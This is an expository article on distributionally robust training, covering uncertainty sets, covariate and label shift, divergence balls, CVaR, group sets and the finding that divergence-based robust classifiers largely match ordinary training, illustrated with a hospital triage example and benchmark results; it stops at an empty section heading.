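# Choosing the Uncertainty Set in Distributionally Robust Training, and Whether Labels May Shift

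## What robust training optimises, and what an uncertainty set contains

Distributionally robust training fits a predictive model to do well on a collection of data distributions, not only the one that generated its training data. The wider field, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), belongs to operations research as much as to machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In machine learning, the decision is which model to choose, and the unknown is the data the model will meet in use. Researchers call the collection of distributions the uncertainty set, or ambiguity set, and its contents largely determine what robust training does.

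### From average loss to worst-case loss

Write x for an input, y for its label, θ for the parameters of a model, and ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), takes n training examples and picks the θ with the smallest mean loss:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The mean estimates the expected loss under P, the distribution that produced the examples. This is sound if n is large and the model's later data also come from P.

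Even then, an average can hide a bad result on a small group. A model with loss 0.1 on 95% of patients and 2.1 on the other 5% has a mean loss of only 0.2. And the data a model is used on often do not come from P. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, fitted a model to predict employment from census records in West Virginia. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. A case study in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) applied a hospital readmission model, fitted on general patients, to patients with heart failure, and accuracy fell from 70% to 53%.

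For example, Hospital A fits a triage model that uses what a nurse records on arrival (age, temperature, symptoms) as the input x to predict the label y, which is whether the patient turns out to need admission. Hospital B then buys the model. The developers at A have no labelled data from B and do not know how B differs from A.

Robust training replaces the mean loss with the loss on the worst distribution in an uncertainty set 𝒰:

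$$\min_\theta \ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

The formula describes a game. A learner proposes θ, and an adversary who sees θ picks the distribution Q in 𝒰 on which that model has the highest expected loss. That loss is the worst-case risk. Because the adversary moves second, the learner cannot prepare for one particular Q and has to choose a model that does not do very badly on any distribution in the set. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem", and ordinary training has no such step. When the adversary may only reweight the training examples, a training algorithm can, in each round, compute every example's loss under the current model, find the adversary's weights, and take a gradient step on the reweighted loss.

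In return, the learner gets a guarantee that the model's expected loss on any Q in the set is at most its worst-case risk (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*). The guarantee does not cover hospital B if its distribution lies outside the set. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022) describe the two extremes in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If the set contains only the true distribution, robust training is ordinary expected-loss minimisation. If it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, robust training guards against the single worst outcome.

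### When the inputs change, and when the labels do

Any distribution over pairs splits into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

P(x) is how often each kind of patient arrives, and P(y | x) is the chance that a patient with given readings needs admission.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Hospital B might serve a retirement town and see far more patients in their eighties than hospital A, while an eighty-year-old with a given temperature and symptoms needs admission equally often at both. The heart-failure case above was mostly covariate shift.

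Under conditional shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same inputs have different label probabilities. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a US hospital where the arrival of COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Daily alerts from a sepsis model rose by 43% while true cases declined, and the hospital had to take the model out of service.

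Label shift starts from the other factorisation, P(x, y) = P(y)P(x | y), and assumes that P(y), the overall frequency of each label, changes while P(x | y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates the assumption with diagnosis: during an outbreak more people have pneumonia, but pneumonia produces the same symptoms as before. Label shift is usually also a restricted form of conditional shift, because changing P(y) generally changes P(y | x). Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 0.1% of arrivals have pneumonia, Bayes' rule puts the chance of pneumonia given a cough at a little under 1%. If the outbreak raises the share to 5%, that chance rises to about 30%. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes an exception: when the input fully determines the label, P(y | x) is always 0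 or 1, so changing the label frequencies does not affect it. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" more broadly, for any change in P(y | x), such as one caused by a new treatment policy.

Whether the labels shift also depends on what the nurse records. If the form has no box for COVID-19, the spread of the virus changes P(sepsis | fever), which is a conditional shift. If x includes a test result, much of the same event becomes a change in how many patients test positive, which is covariate shift. Cai and colleagues list such unrecorded factors among the causes of conditional shift, along with changes in measurement error and user behaviour. One of their remedies is to look for further inputs that make the relationship stable again. They also stress that P(y | x) can be compared between two places only for inputs that occur in both. If hospital A never saw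 a child, we cannot tell from its records whether children's symptoms imply the same risk of sepsis at A and B. Covariate shift is therefore an assumption about a particular list of recorded features, and for rare inputs it may be impossible to check.

### The four families of sets

Designing an uncertainty set means choosing its centre, which factor of the distribution may change, and a radius that limits how far it may change. The centre is normally the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each training example, though the definitions are simpler to write with P. A joint set lets the adversary reweight whole pairs (x, y), and so change P(y | x), while a covariate-only set lets the adversary change only P(x).

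Early work defined the set without a radius, by fixing a few moments, such as the mean and variance, and admitting every distribution that matched them. Kuhn and colleagues observe that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always contain some that ample data would rule out. Most later designs use a neighbourhood of the data instead. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Python library of 14 formulations, with separate versions for shifts in x and shifts in y given x.

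The *f-divergence ball* contains every reweighting of P whose weights are not too uneven:

$$\mathcal{U}_f(\rho) = \Big\{Q \ll P \;:\; \int f\big(dQ/dP\big)\,dP \;\le\; \rho\Big\}$$

The integral is the f-divergence of Q from P. The ratio dQ/dP is how much more often a case occurs under Q than under P, f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and Q ≪ P means that Q puts no weight on anything that never happens under P. The function f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence. With χ², a radius of 0.5 is enough for the adversary to discard half of the patient records and double the weight of the rest, and a radius of 4.5 is enough to discard nine-tenths. The adversary cannot add a patient who is not in the file. Applied to pairs, the ball is a joint set, so Duchi and Namkoong call it more conservative than most domain adaptation methods,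 which consider only covariate shift. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) examines how, in classification, training against the ball can return the same classifier as ordinary training.

The *subpopulation set* contains every distribution that makes up at least a share α of the training distribution:

$$\mathcal{U}_\alpha = \{Q : P = \beta Q + (1-\beta)Q' \ \text{for some } Q' \text{ and some } \beta \ge \alpha\} = \left\{Q : \frac{dQ}{dP} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\right\}$$

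Its worst-case risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a quantity that finance uses to measure large losses:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta; x, y) - \eta)_+\big]\right\}$$

The subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The best η is the threshold that only the worst share α of losses exceed, and the expression then equals the average of those losses. For 1,000 patients and α = 0.1, this is the mean of the 100 largest losses, so nobody has to identify the vulnerable patients in advance.

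The drawback of a joint set is that the adversary can select examples by their labels. If 100 of 1,000 patients with identical records turn out to need admission, an adversary with α = 0.1 may select exactly those 100, which raises the probability of admission for that record from 10% to 100%. Nothing in the records distinguishes these patients, so they can be identified as a subpopulation only after their outcomes are known. A covariate-only set caps the ratio Q(x)/P(x) at 1/α and keeps P(y | x) fixed. The adversary then cannot raise the probability of admission in this example, because all 1,000 patients share the same x.

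The *group set* contains all mixtures of a fixed list of groups, with each group's own distribution left as it is:

$$\mathcal{U}_G = \Big\{\sum_g q_g P_g : q_g \ge 0, \ \sum_g q_g = 1\Big\}$$

The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst group, and the worst-case risk is the largest group loss. The drawbacks, according to Duchi's tutorial slides *Robustness and Optimization* (2020), are that someone must define the groups beforehand and that the computation may become hard when there are many overlapping groups. If the groups differ in P(y | x), changing the mixture changes P(y | x) too, but only to a blend of the relationships already present in the groups. This adversary is therefore much more constrained than one who picks patients by their outcomes.

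The *Wasserstein ball* contains every distribution that the adversary can reach by moving the data points a small distance on average:

$$\mathcal{U}_W(\delta) = \{Q : W_c(Q, P) \le \delta\}, \qquad W_c(Q, P) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z, z')\sim\pi}\big[c(z, z')\big]$$

Here z = (x, y), c(z, z′) is the cost of moving a unit of probability between z′ and z, and π ranges over all the ways to transport P into Q. Unlike an adversary that can only reweight patients, this one can produce readings that no patient in the file had, for example by changing a temperature of 38.2 to 38.6. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews several examples in which changing a label has infinite cost. This restriction resembles the covariate-shift assumption but is weaker, because P(y | x) can still change. Each patient keeps their label while their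 readings move, so a patient who needed admission can end up with readings that used to be harmless, which changes P(y | x) at those readings.

### Sampling error, real change and bad data

The same min-max formula serves two purposes that are easy to confuse, and the radius tells them apart.

One purpose is to guard against sampling error. Hospital A's 10,000 records are a sample, and a model can fit their accidents. Nothing in the world has changed; the analyst just does not know P exactly. As n grows the empirical distribution approaches P, so the radius should shrink, typically as ρ/n for a constant ρ. For a small radius δ and a smooth f, Blanchet and colleagues give an expansion that shows what the adversary then does:

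$$\text{worst-case risk} \approx \text{mean loss} + \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{f''(1)}\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

This kind of robust training is ordinary training plus a penalty on variation in the loss across examples. With the χ²-divergence and δ = 2/n, the penalty is 2/√n standard deviations of the loss, which is 0.2 standard deviations for 100 records and 0.02 for 10,000. Its value is debatable even as a way to penalise variation. Blanchet and colleagues concede that the robust estimate has more bias than the ordinary one in large samples, and they look for its benefits in small samples and in aims other than mean squared error.

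The other purpose is to guard against a real change between training and use, which is what hospital B needs. Collecting more records from A doesn't make B any more similar to A, so the radius stays fixed as n grows. A radius chosen for one purpose doesn't suit the other. For example, a χ² ball of radius 2/n around 10,000 records lets the adversary discard only about 0.04% of them, which gives almost no protection when the model is used at a hospital in a different town.

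Blanchet and colleagues do not see the size of a fixed radius as a purely statistical question, because it depends on how much risk the decision-maker will bear. Duchi and Namkoong leave the general choice open and offer two rules of thumb. The first is to sort the training data by label value, split them into five groups, and keep the setting that does best on held-out data from the worst group. The second is to tune on a small extra dataset from a population known to fare badly, if there is one. Both use variation within the available data as a proxy for a change that nobody has yet seen.

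Classical robust statistics addresses a different problem, in which the training data themselves are corrupted. In Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model, the analyst wants to learn about P but receives data from (1 − ε)P + εH, where H is an arbitrary distribution. A single age mistyped as 999 can ruin a sample mean. Blanchet and colleagues distinguish the two problems by when the adversary acts. In robust statistics, the adversary has already corrupted the data, and the statistician can try to undo the damage by minimising over both θ and plausible corrected distributions. In distributionally robust training, the adversary acts after the model is fixed, so the minimum over distributions is replaced by a maximum. In practice, robust statistics tends to give less weight to the points that fit worst, whereas training over a divergence ball gives them more. If hospital A's file records the wrong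 outcome for some patients, distributionally robust training may well concentrate on them.

### What the best possible model can achieve

What the nurse can record does not fully determine whether a patient is admitted, so no model predicts admission perfectly. For each x, the Bayes predictor gives the answer with the lowest expected loss under P(y | x). Its expected loss is called the irreducible loss. A model's excess loss, or regret, on a distribution is its loss minus the lowest achievable loss on that distribution. This is the part of the loss that a better model could remove.

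A change of distribution can change both parts. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) shows this in a simulation that compares predictors derived from the original distribution with oracle predictors derived from the shifted one. The oracle bounds what any predictor with the same information can do, and its accuracy changes with the shift because the task gets easier or harder. If the triage model does worse at B, the reason may be that B's patients are harder to classify. An adversary that uses only raw loss does not distinguish harder patients from a poorly fitted model, so it can pick a distribution with nearly random labels, where retraining gains nothing.

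A robust objective is attainable when some available model has acceptable loss on every distribution in the set. Whether it is attainable depends critically on whether the labels may shift. In a covariate-only set, P(y | x) is the same for every distribution, so a single Bayes predictor is optimal on all of them. If the model class contains that predictor, the learner faces no trade-off between distributions, although the loss may still be high where the labels are noisy. In a joint set, the best predictor differs between distributions, and there may be no model with acceptable loss on all of them.

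The 1,000 patients with identical records show how this goes wrong. The sensible forecast is a 10% chance of admission, which has an average log loss of about 0.33. Under the joint subpopulation set with α = 0.1, the adversary can make the admission rate anything from 0 to 100%. The forecast with the smallest worst-case loss is then 50%, which ignores the admission rate in the data and has a loss of 0.69 whatever the adversary does.

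Duchi and Namkoong analyse a related case in which the groups are real but hidden. Several populations have different average outcomes, and the model must predict one number for everyone. Ordinary training predicts the overall mean. As α goes to zero, the CVaR prediction moves to the centre of the smallest ball containing all the group averages, without using group labels. Suppose two populations average 0 and 10, with 90% of people in the first and noise of variance 1 in each. Ordinary training predicts 1, for an excess squared error of 1 in the majority and 81 in the minority. Robust training predicts 5, for an excess of 25 in both. The worst-case excess falls by a factor of more than three, but neither population gets a good prediction. Whether this counts as attainable depends on whether an excess of 25 is acceptable. Predicting well for both populations would require an input that tells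 them apart, which no choice of α can supply.

At the other extreme, one parameter may be best everywhere. Duchi and Namkoong show that in linear regression with a correct model and symmetric, single-peaked noise, the true coefficients minimise the robust objective for every f-divergence. They also minimise the ordinary objective, so the adversary does not change the target.

Their simulation of a pure conditional shift falls between these cases. They fitted linear classifiers to 100 examples, then rotated the true labelling rule in steps until it was reversed, keeping P(x) fixed. Average-loss training had the lowest mean loss with no rotation, and the most robust setting had the lowest under large rotations. Some of that advantage probably comes from caution. A classifier that scores every input zero has a loss of 1 under both the original rule and its reverse, while a confident classifier's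 loss rises sharply when the rule is reversed.

The developers at hospital A face the same difficulty when they choose a radius. A small set around their own records may not contain hospital B, in which case the guarantee holds but doesn't apply to B. If they widen a joint set until it is sure to contain B, it will also contain a hospital where fever signals danger and another where it signals nothing, and the model with the best worst-case performance may be one that ignores fever.

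## Allowing any reweighting of the data: divergence balls in classification

A developer who chooses an f-divergence ball has to predict only how much the distribution may change overall, not which patients or labels will change. In classification, however, Weihua Hu, Gang Niu, Issei Sato and Masashi Sugiyama argued in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018) that training against such a ball tends to yield the classifier that best suits the training distribution, which is what ordinary training already aims for. They supported this with three theorems and proposed a narrower uncertainty set.

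### Distributions as weights

Write r(x, y) for the ratio dQ/dP. For any Q in the ball,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_P[r(x,y)\,\ell(\theta;x,y)]$$

so choosing a distribution amounts to choosing weights. With n training examples and losses ℓᵢ(θ), the robust objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_{r}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i \ge 0,\quad \frac1n\sum_i r_i = 1,\quad \frac1n\sum_i f(r_i)\le\rho$$

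The first two constraints make the weights a probability distribution, and the last keeps that distribution within radius ρ. None of the constraints involves xᵢ or yᵢ, so the adversary chooses the weights using only the losses. Hu and colleagues hold ρ constant as n grows because they are concerned with real changes in the distribution, not sampling error.

### Worst-case error ranks models as ordinary error does

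The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its mean is the error rate. Theorem 1 compares two models, A and B, under this loss. If A's worst-case error is below 1, then A has a lower worst-case error than B exactly when it has a lower ordinary error. If A's worst-case error is 1, then every model with the same or a higher ordinary error also has a worst-case error of 1.

The proof uses the fact that, under this loss, a model gets each example either right or wrong. Suppose the adversary puts uneven weights on the examples the model gets wrong. Replacing those weights with their average leaves the total weight on errors unchanged, and because f is convex, it cannot increase the divergence. The same argument applies to the examples the model gets right. The adversary therefore needs only two numbers, a weight for errors and a weight for correct answers, and the worst-case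 error depends on the model only through its ordinary error p. It rises with p because, when a model makes more errors, the adversary can reach any given worst-case error with weights closer to 1, which uses less of the allowed divergence.

For the χ² ball, Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, give the relationship in closed form:

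$$\text{worst-case error} = p + \sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)} \quad\text{if } p < \frac{1}{1+2\rho}, \qquad\text{and } 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

At ρ = 0.5, an ordinary error of 5% becomes a worst-case error of 27%, 10% becomes 40%, 20% becomes 60%, and any error of 50% or more becomes 100%. In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) derived an even simpler formula for the subpopulation set, where the worst-case error is p/α, capped at 1. Both formulas rank models in the same order as ordinary error does, apart from ties at 1. If the developers at hospital A compare ten triage models by worst-case error over the ball, they will pick the one with the lowest ordinary error, unless all ten score 1 and the comparison is useless.

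The adversary's freedom to change P(y | x) explains only part of this. Zhai and colleagues assume that every input has a single correct label. Reweighting pairs is then the same as reweighting inputs, so the set is in effect covariate-only, yet the adversary can still upweight exactly the inputs that the model gets wrong. Keeping P(y | x) fixed helps when labels are noisy, as with the 1,000 identical patient records, but when labels are clean, the set must also restrict which inputs can gain weight together.

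### Unlimited models make the same decisions

Developers rarely train on the 0-1 loss because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. They train instead on a surrogate such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy, whose worst-case value is not a function of the error rate. Theorem 2 covers this case in an idealised setting where P is known exactly and the model can be any function of x. It requires f to be differentiable and the surrogate to treat the labels symmetrically. The surrogate must also be classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising it over all functions gives the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable label for each x.

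Under these conditions, the robust model predicts the same label as the Bayes classifier of the *training* distribution wherever the adversary's distribution puts any weight. With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and a bounded loss, the adversary never reduces a weight to zero, so the two classifiers agree on every input that occurs in training.

Hu and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain record need admission, but the robust model predicts that they do not. The model is the best response to the adversary's distribution, so "no admission" must be the more probable label under that distribution. The adversary must therefore have given the 30% who went home larger weights than the 70% who stayed. But the model's loss is higher on the patients who stayed, so the adversary could increase the expected loss by moving a little weight back to them.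 This would also make the weights more even, so the new distribution would still lie in the ball. The adversary's original distribution was therefore not the worst one.

### A worked example with 10% label noise

The theorem is about decisions, and the forecasts behind them can still change a great deal, as they did for the 1,000 identical records at α = 0.1. Suppose every input has label 1 with probability 0.9, the model forecasts a probability s for label 1, and the uncertainty set contains all subpopulations of share α. The adversary can raise the share of label 0 from 0.1 to 0.1/α, or to 1 if that ratio exceeds 1, by keeping every example with label 0 and dropping some of the others. This is the adversary's best move as long as s is above 0.5. Under log loss, the model's best forecast is therefore s = 1 − 0.1/α when α is above 0.2. When α is 0.2 or below, the adversary can split the labels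 evenly, and the best forecast is 0.5.

| α | Robust forecast for label 1 | Its log loss on the training distribution | Its worst-case log loss | Worst-case log loss of the forecast 0.9 | Worst-case error of always predicting label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.362 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.984 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 1 |

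At α = 0.5 the trade-off is defensible. The forecast becomes a little less confident, its ordinary loss rises by about 0.04, and its worst-case loss falls by about the same amount. At α = 0.25 the forecast still gives label 1 the higher probability, so the decision is unchanged, but most of the information about how probable label 1 is has been lost. At α = 0.1 the forecast is 50/50, as it was for the identical records.

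Switching to the 0-1 loss does not help at α = 0.1. Every classifier then has a worst-case error of 1, including the one that always predicts label 1 and the one that always predicts label 0, which is wrong on 90% of the training data. A good model and a terrible one therefore get the same objective value.

A moderate divergence ball can have the same effect. With 10% label noise, a KL radius of about 0.51 is enough for the adversary to make the labels 50/50 at every input, and Hu and colleagues used nearly that radius, 0.5, in their experiments.

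### Robust training as ordinary training with a steeper loss

Theorem 3 drops the two idealisations, so it applies to a finite dataset and to any differentiable model with a single real-valued output ŷ, including a linear model or a deep network. According to the theorem, any stationary point of the robust objective (a θ where its gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. "Steeper" means that the slope of the new loss in ŷ is the old slope multiplied by a non-negative, non-decreasing function of the old loss.

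The reason is again that the constraints treat all examples alike. The adversary never gives a smaller weight to a larger loss, because swapping the two weights would increase the total and leave the divergence unchanged. Examples with equal losses can share equal weights. The weight is therefore a non-decreasing function h of the loss, and the condition for a stationary point is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(\ell_i)\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \hat y_i}\,\nabla_\theta \hat y_i = 0$$

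This is the condition for ordinary training on a loss whose slope is h(ℓ) ∂ℓ/∂ŷ.

With the KL divergence, the adversary's weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where γ depends on the radius, and the new, steeper loss is γ exp(ℓ/γ) up to a constant factor. Take the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the score ŷ multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). At γ = 1 it becomes the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ plus a constant. A badly misclassified example at m = −5 has a logistic loss of about 5 and an exponential loss of about 148. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li and Beirami, 2021) studies exponential tilting as a training method in its own right and relates it to both CVaR and robust optimisation. A positive tilt emphasises the largest losses, as the KL adversary does, while a negative tilt reduces their influence, which is preferable if they come from bad data.

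A steeper version of a convex, calibrated margin loss is still calibrated under a mild condition, which the KL ball always meets. Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training, like ordinary training, aims for the best classifier for the training distribution, but is more sensitive to outliers. That describes the tendency fairly, but it doesn't show that the two methods return the same classifier. Calibration guarantees the Bayes classifier only when the model can be any function. A linear model has to compromise, and a steeper loss can change which examples it gets wrong. The steeper loss also depends on the solution, so nobody can write it down before training. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) therefore overstates the result when it describes it as showing that divergence sets don't produce different classifiers. In the experiments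 below, these sets often do produce different classifiers, usually with a higher error rate.

One can also keep the loss and change the data. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) proves that, for a finite collection of distributions, any local minimum of the robust objective is a stationary point of ordinary expected loss on some mixture of them. A training set re-curated to match that mixture would therefore have the same stationary point. However, the right mixture depends on the losses, so one still has to solve the robust problem or guess the mixture.

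Regression is different because developers usually train and evaluate on the same loss. A steeper squared loss can then provide the robustness that the objective is designed for, and it does change the predictions, as in the earlier example of two hidden populations averaging 0 and 10. Hu and colleagues warn that outliers can do great damage in regression. The 0-1 theorem is also irrelevant when users need a classifier's probabilities and not just its labels, and the danger there is the coin-flip forecast.

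### Tying the weights together

The diagnosis in the paper is that the adversary's weights on different examples are not tied to one another. Each rᵢ can move independently, so the adversary simply puts more weight wherever the loss is larger, and all three proofs use that freedom. The remedy is to restrict it. Hu and colleagues assign each example to a category z, which they call latent, and assume that only the shares of the categories change:

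$$Q(x,y\mid z) = P(x,y\mid z), \qquad Q(z) \ne P(z)$$

All examples in a category now share one weight w(z). If R_z(θ) is the model's expected loss within category z, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{w \ge 0}\ \sum_z P(z)\,w(z)\,R_z(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z P(z)\,w(z)=1,\quad \sum_z P(z)\,f(w(z))\le\rho$$

This is a group set with a limit on how far the mixture can move from the training shares. Despite the word "latent", the user has to supply the categories; the algorithm does not discover them. The paper suggests class labels, finer sub-categories of the classes (types A, B and C within "flu"), or the time and place of data collection.

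Theorem 1 no longer applies, and a small case shows why. Suppose that two categories each hold half the data. Model A has a 10% error in both, while model B has 5% in one and 15% in the other. Their ordinary errors are equal, so a divergence ball over single examples cannot separate them. For the Pearson divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)², and a radius that is not too large, the structured worst-case risk is

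$$R(\theta) + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_z P(z)\,\big(R_z(\theta)-R(\theta)\big)^2}$$

which is the ordinary risk plus a penalty for uneven performance across categories. With ρ = 0.25, A scores 10% and B scores 12.5%. Because both terms can be estimated by cross-validation, the authors suggest using them to choose ρ, by increasing it until the penalty is acceptably small or the loss in ordinary accuracy becomes too large. The computation is cheap, since for the Pearson divergence the adversary's weights have a closed form at such radii and for KL they require only a search over one number.

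This remedy still allows P(y | x) to change, so it doesn't impose covariate shift. If the categories are the classes, the set contains label shifts of limited size, and P(y | x) changes with the class shares according to Bayes' rule. The adversary can no longer pick individual patients by their outcomes within a category. The protection this gives depends on the categories. In the worked example, where the inputs carry no information about the label, grouping by class gives the adversary exactly the same power as before, and training again produces a coin flip. Grouping by hospital ward gives the adversary nothing to exploit if every ward has the same 90/10 split. The user therefore has to know something about the coming shift, and the method provides no way to check whether that knowledge is right.

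### What happened on eight datasets

Hu and colleagues compared ordinary training, training against the unstructured ball and training against the structured set. They used six UCI datasets, ranging from 748 to 32,561 examples, plus the MNIST digits and the 20 Newsgroups texts. All models were linear, with softmax outputs and cross-entropy loss. The main experiment used a KL ball of radius 0.5 and averaged results over 50 random train-test splits. The table gives error rates with the classes as the categories. "Structured worst case" is the error on held-out data after an adversary reweights the classes within the same radius.

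| Dataset | Ordinary error: ordinary training | Ordinary error: structured set | Structured worst case: ordinary training | Structured worst case: unstructured ball | Structured worst case: structured set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| adult | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| fourclass | 24.0% | 27.2% | 36.9% | 38.0% | 29.5% |
| phishing | 6.1% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
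| 20 Newsgroups | 28.9% | 34.7% | 44.1% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| satimage | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| letter | 14.3% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

The results on the "adult" dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person's income is high, fit the theory almost perfectly. Training with the unstructured ball left the worst-case error at 30.4% and the ordinary error almost unchanged at 15.4%. But log loss on ordinary test data rose from 0.33 to 0.65, while worst-case log loss over the ball fell from 1.28 to 0.69, the value for a coin flip. Robust training achieved its objective by pushing the predicted probabilities toward one half. On "blood" and "fourclass", ordinary and worst-case log loss were both 0.69. On "blood", the error rate of these models also varied much more between splits, with a standard deviation of 5.0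 points against 0.7 for ordinary training, probably because tiny differences decide the label when every score is close to zero.

The structured set cut the worst-case error on "adult" to 19.1% but raised ordinary error by 3.4 points. It had lower worst-case error than ordinary training on seven of the eight datasets, and on "phishing" it achieved this without raising ordinary error.

The exception is "satimage", a six-class problem with satellite images, where the structured set raised ordinary error by seven points and left worst-case error unchanged. Worst-case log loss fell slightly, from 1.41 to 1.38, but structured training still uses a surrogate loss, which can improve without changing any decisions. With the six classes merged into two and the original classes serving as sub-categories, the structured set reduced worst-case error on the same data from 62.1% to 50.5%.

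With the Pearson divergence at the same nominal radius, the gains were generally smaller. The worst case on MNIST fell from 13.3% to 13.1%, and on "letter" with sub-categories it rose from 38.0% to 38.9%.

These tests favour the structured set because the adversary used to score the models has the same categories, divergence and radius as the one used in training. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they expected this result. The experiment shows that the method achieves its training objective on new data from the same source, but it doesn't test a real shift or a case where the user has chosen the wrong categories.

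### Replies and extensions

Theorem 1 assumes that a model always makes the same prediction for the same input. Zhai and colleagues drop that assumption and let the classifier pick one of several models at random for each prediction. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate and at least four are right on every example. Any one of these models has a worst-case error of 1 over subpopulations of share 0.1. A random draw from the five has an error of at most 0.2 on any example, so its worst-case error is 0.2, and its average accuracy is still 90%. Zhai and colleagues trained such ensembles by boosting, which gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong when training each new one. They tested the ensembles on reoffending records (COMPAS), photographs of faces (CelebA) and the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets. For small α, the ensembles had much lower worst-case error than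 a single ordinarily trained network. Training 30 models took three to six times as long as training one.

The five-model example supports randomising less than it seems to, because a plain majority vote of those models would be right every time. Randomising also doesn't solve the problem of noisy labels. In the 90/10 example with α = 0.1, the best random classifier predicts each label half the time, which reduces the worst-case error from 1 to 0.5 but raises the ordinary error from 0.1 to 0.5. Zhai and colleagues point out that a rejected credit-card applicant could keep applying until approved by chance, and that the ensembles do better on the worst-off examples by doing worse on the majority.

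Aigner-Horev and colleagues accept the equivalence and ask how much data is needed to guarantee a low worst-case error. Ordinary training already solves the robust problem on the sample, so no new algorithm is necessary, but the guarantee can require far more data. With a χ² ball of radius 0.5, keeping the worst-case error below 10% requires an ordinary error of about 0.8%, and keeping it below 1% requires about 0.01%. If some available classifier makes no errors, the number of examples needed for a target ε therefore grows as 1/ε² instead of the usual 1/ε. If no available classifier is perfect, the rate for this ball remains the usual 1/ε², though a larger radius still increases the number of examples needed.

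Other researchers use the classes as the categories. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) train a single classifier for a broad family of label shifts, so it doesn't need retraining for each new setting. They report significant gains over several baselines on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) combines the idea with adversarial training, in which the learner fits deliberately perturbed images. The adversary reweights whole classes within a χ² ball, giving the most weight to the classes on which the perturbations do the most damage.

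Reweighting can also fail to change the learned model when the model is large enough to fit every training example, whether the uncertainty set is structured or unstructured. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study methods that train on reweighted losses, including those that update the weights during training. For a linear model with more parameters than examples, linearly independent inputs and squared loss, every such method that drives the training error to zero reaches the same parameters as ordinary training from the same starting point. This is because each gradient step is a combination of the training inputs, whatever the weights, and only one combination fits all the labels. In their demonstration, a model with 784 parameters learned from five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, and ordinary training,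 fixed reweighting and group-based robust training all converged to the same solution. They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks, and *Contextures* (2025) restates the conclusion for overparameterised models. Regularisation can lead the methods to different solutions, but only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

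## Broad subpopulation sets on large, noisy datasets

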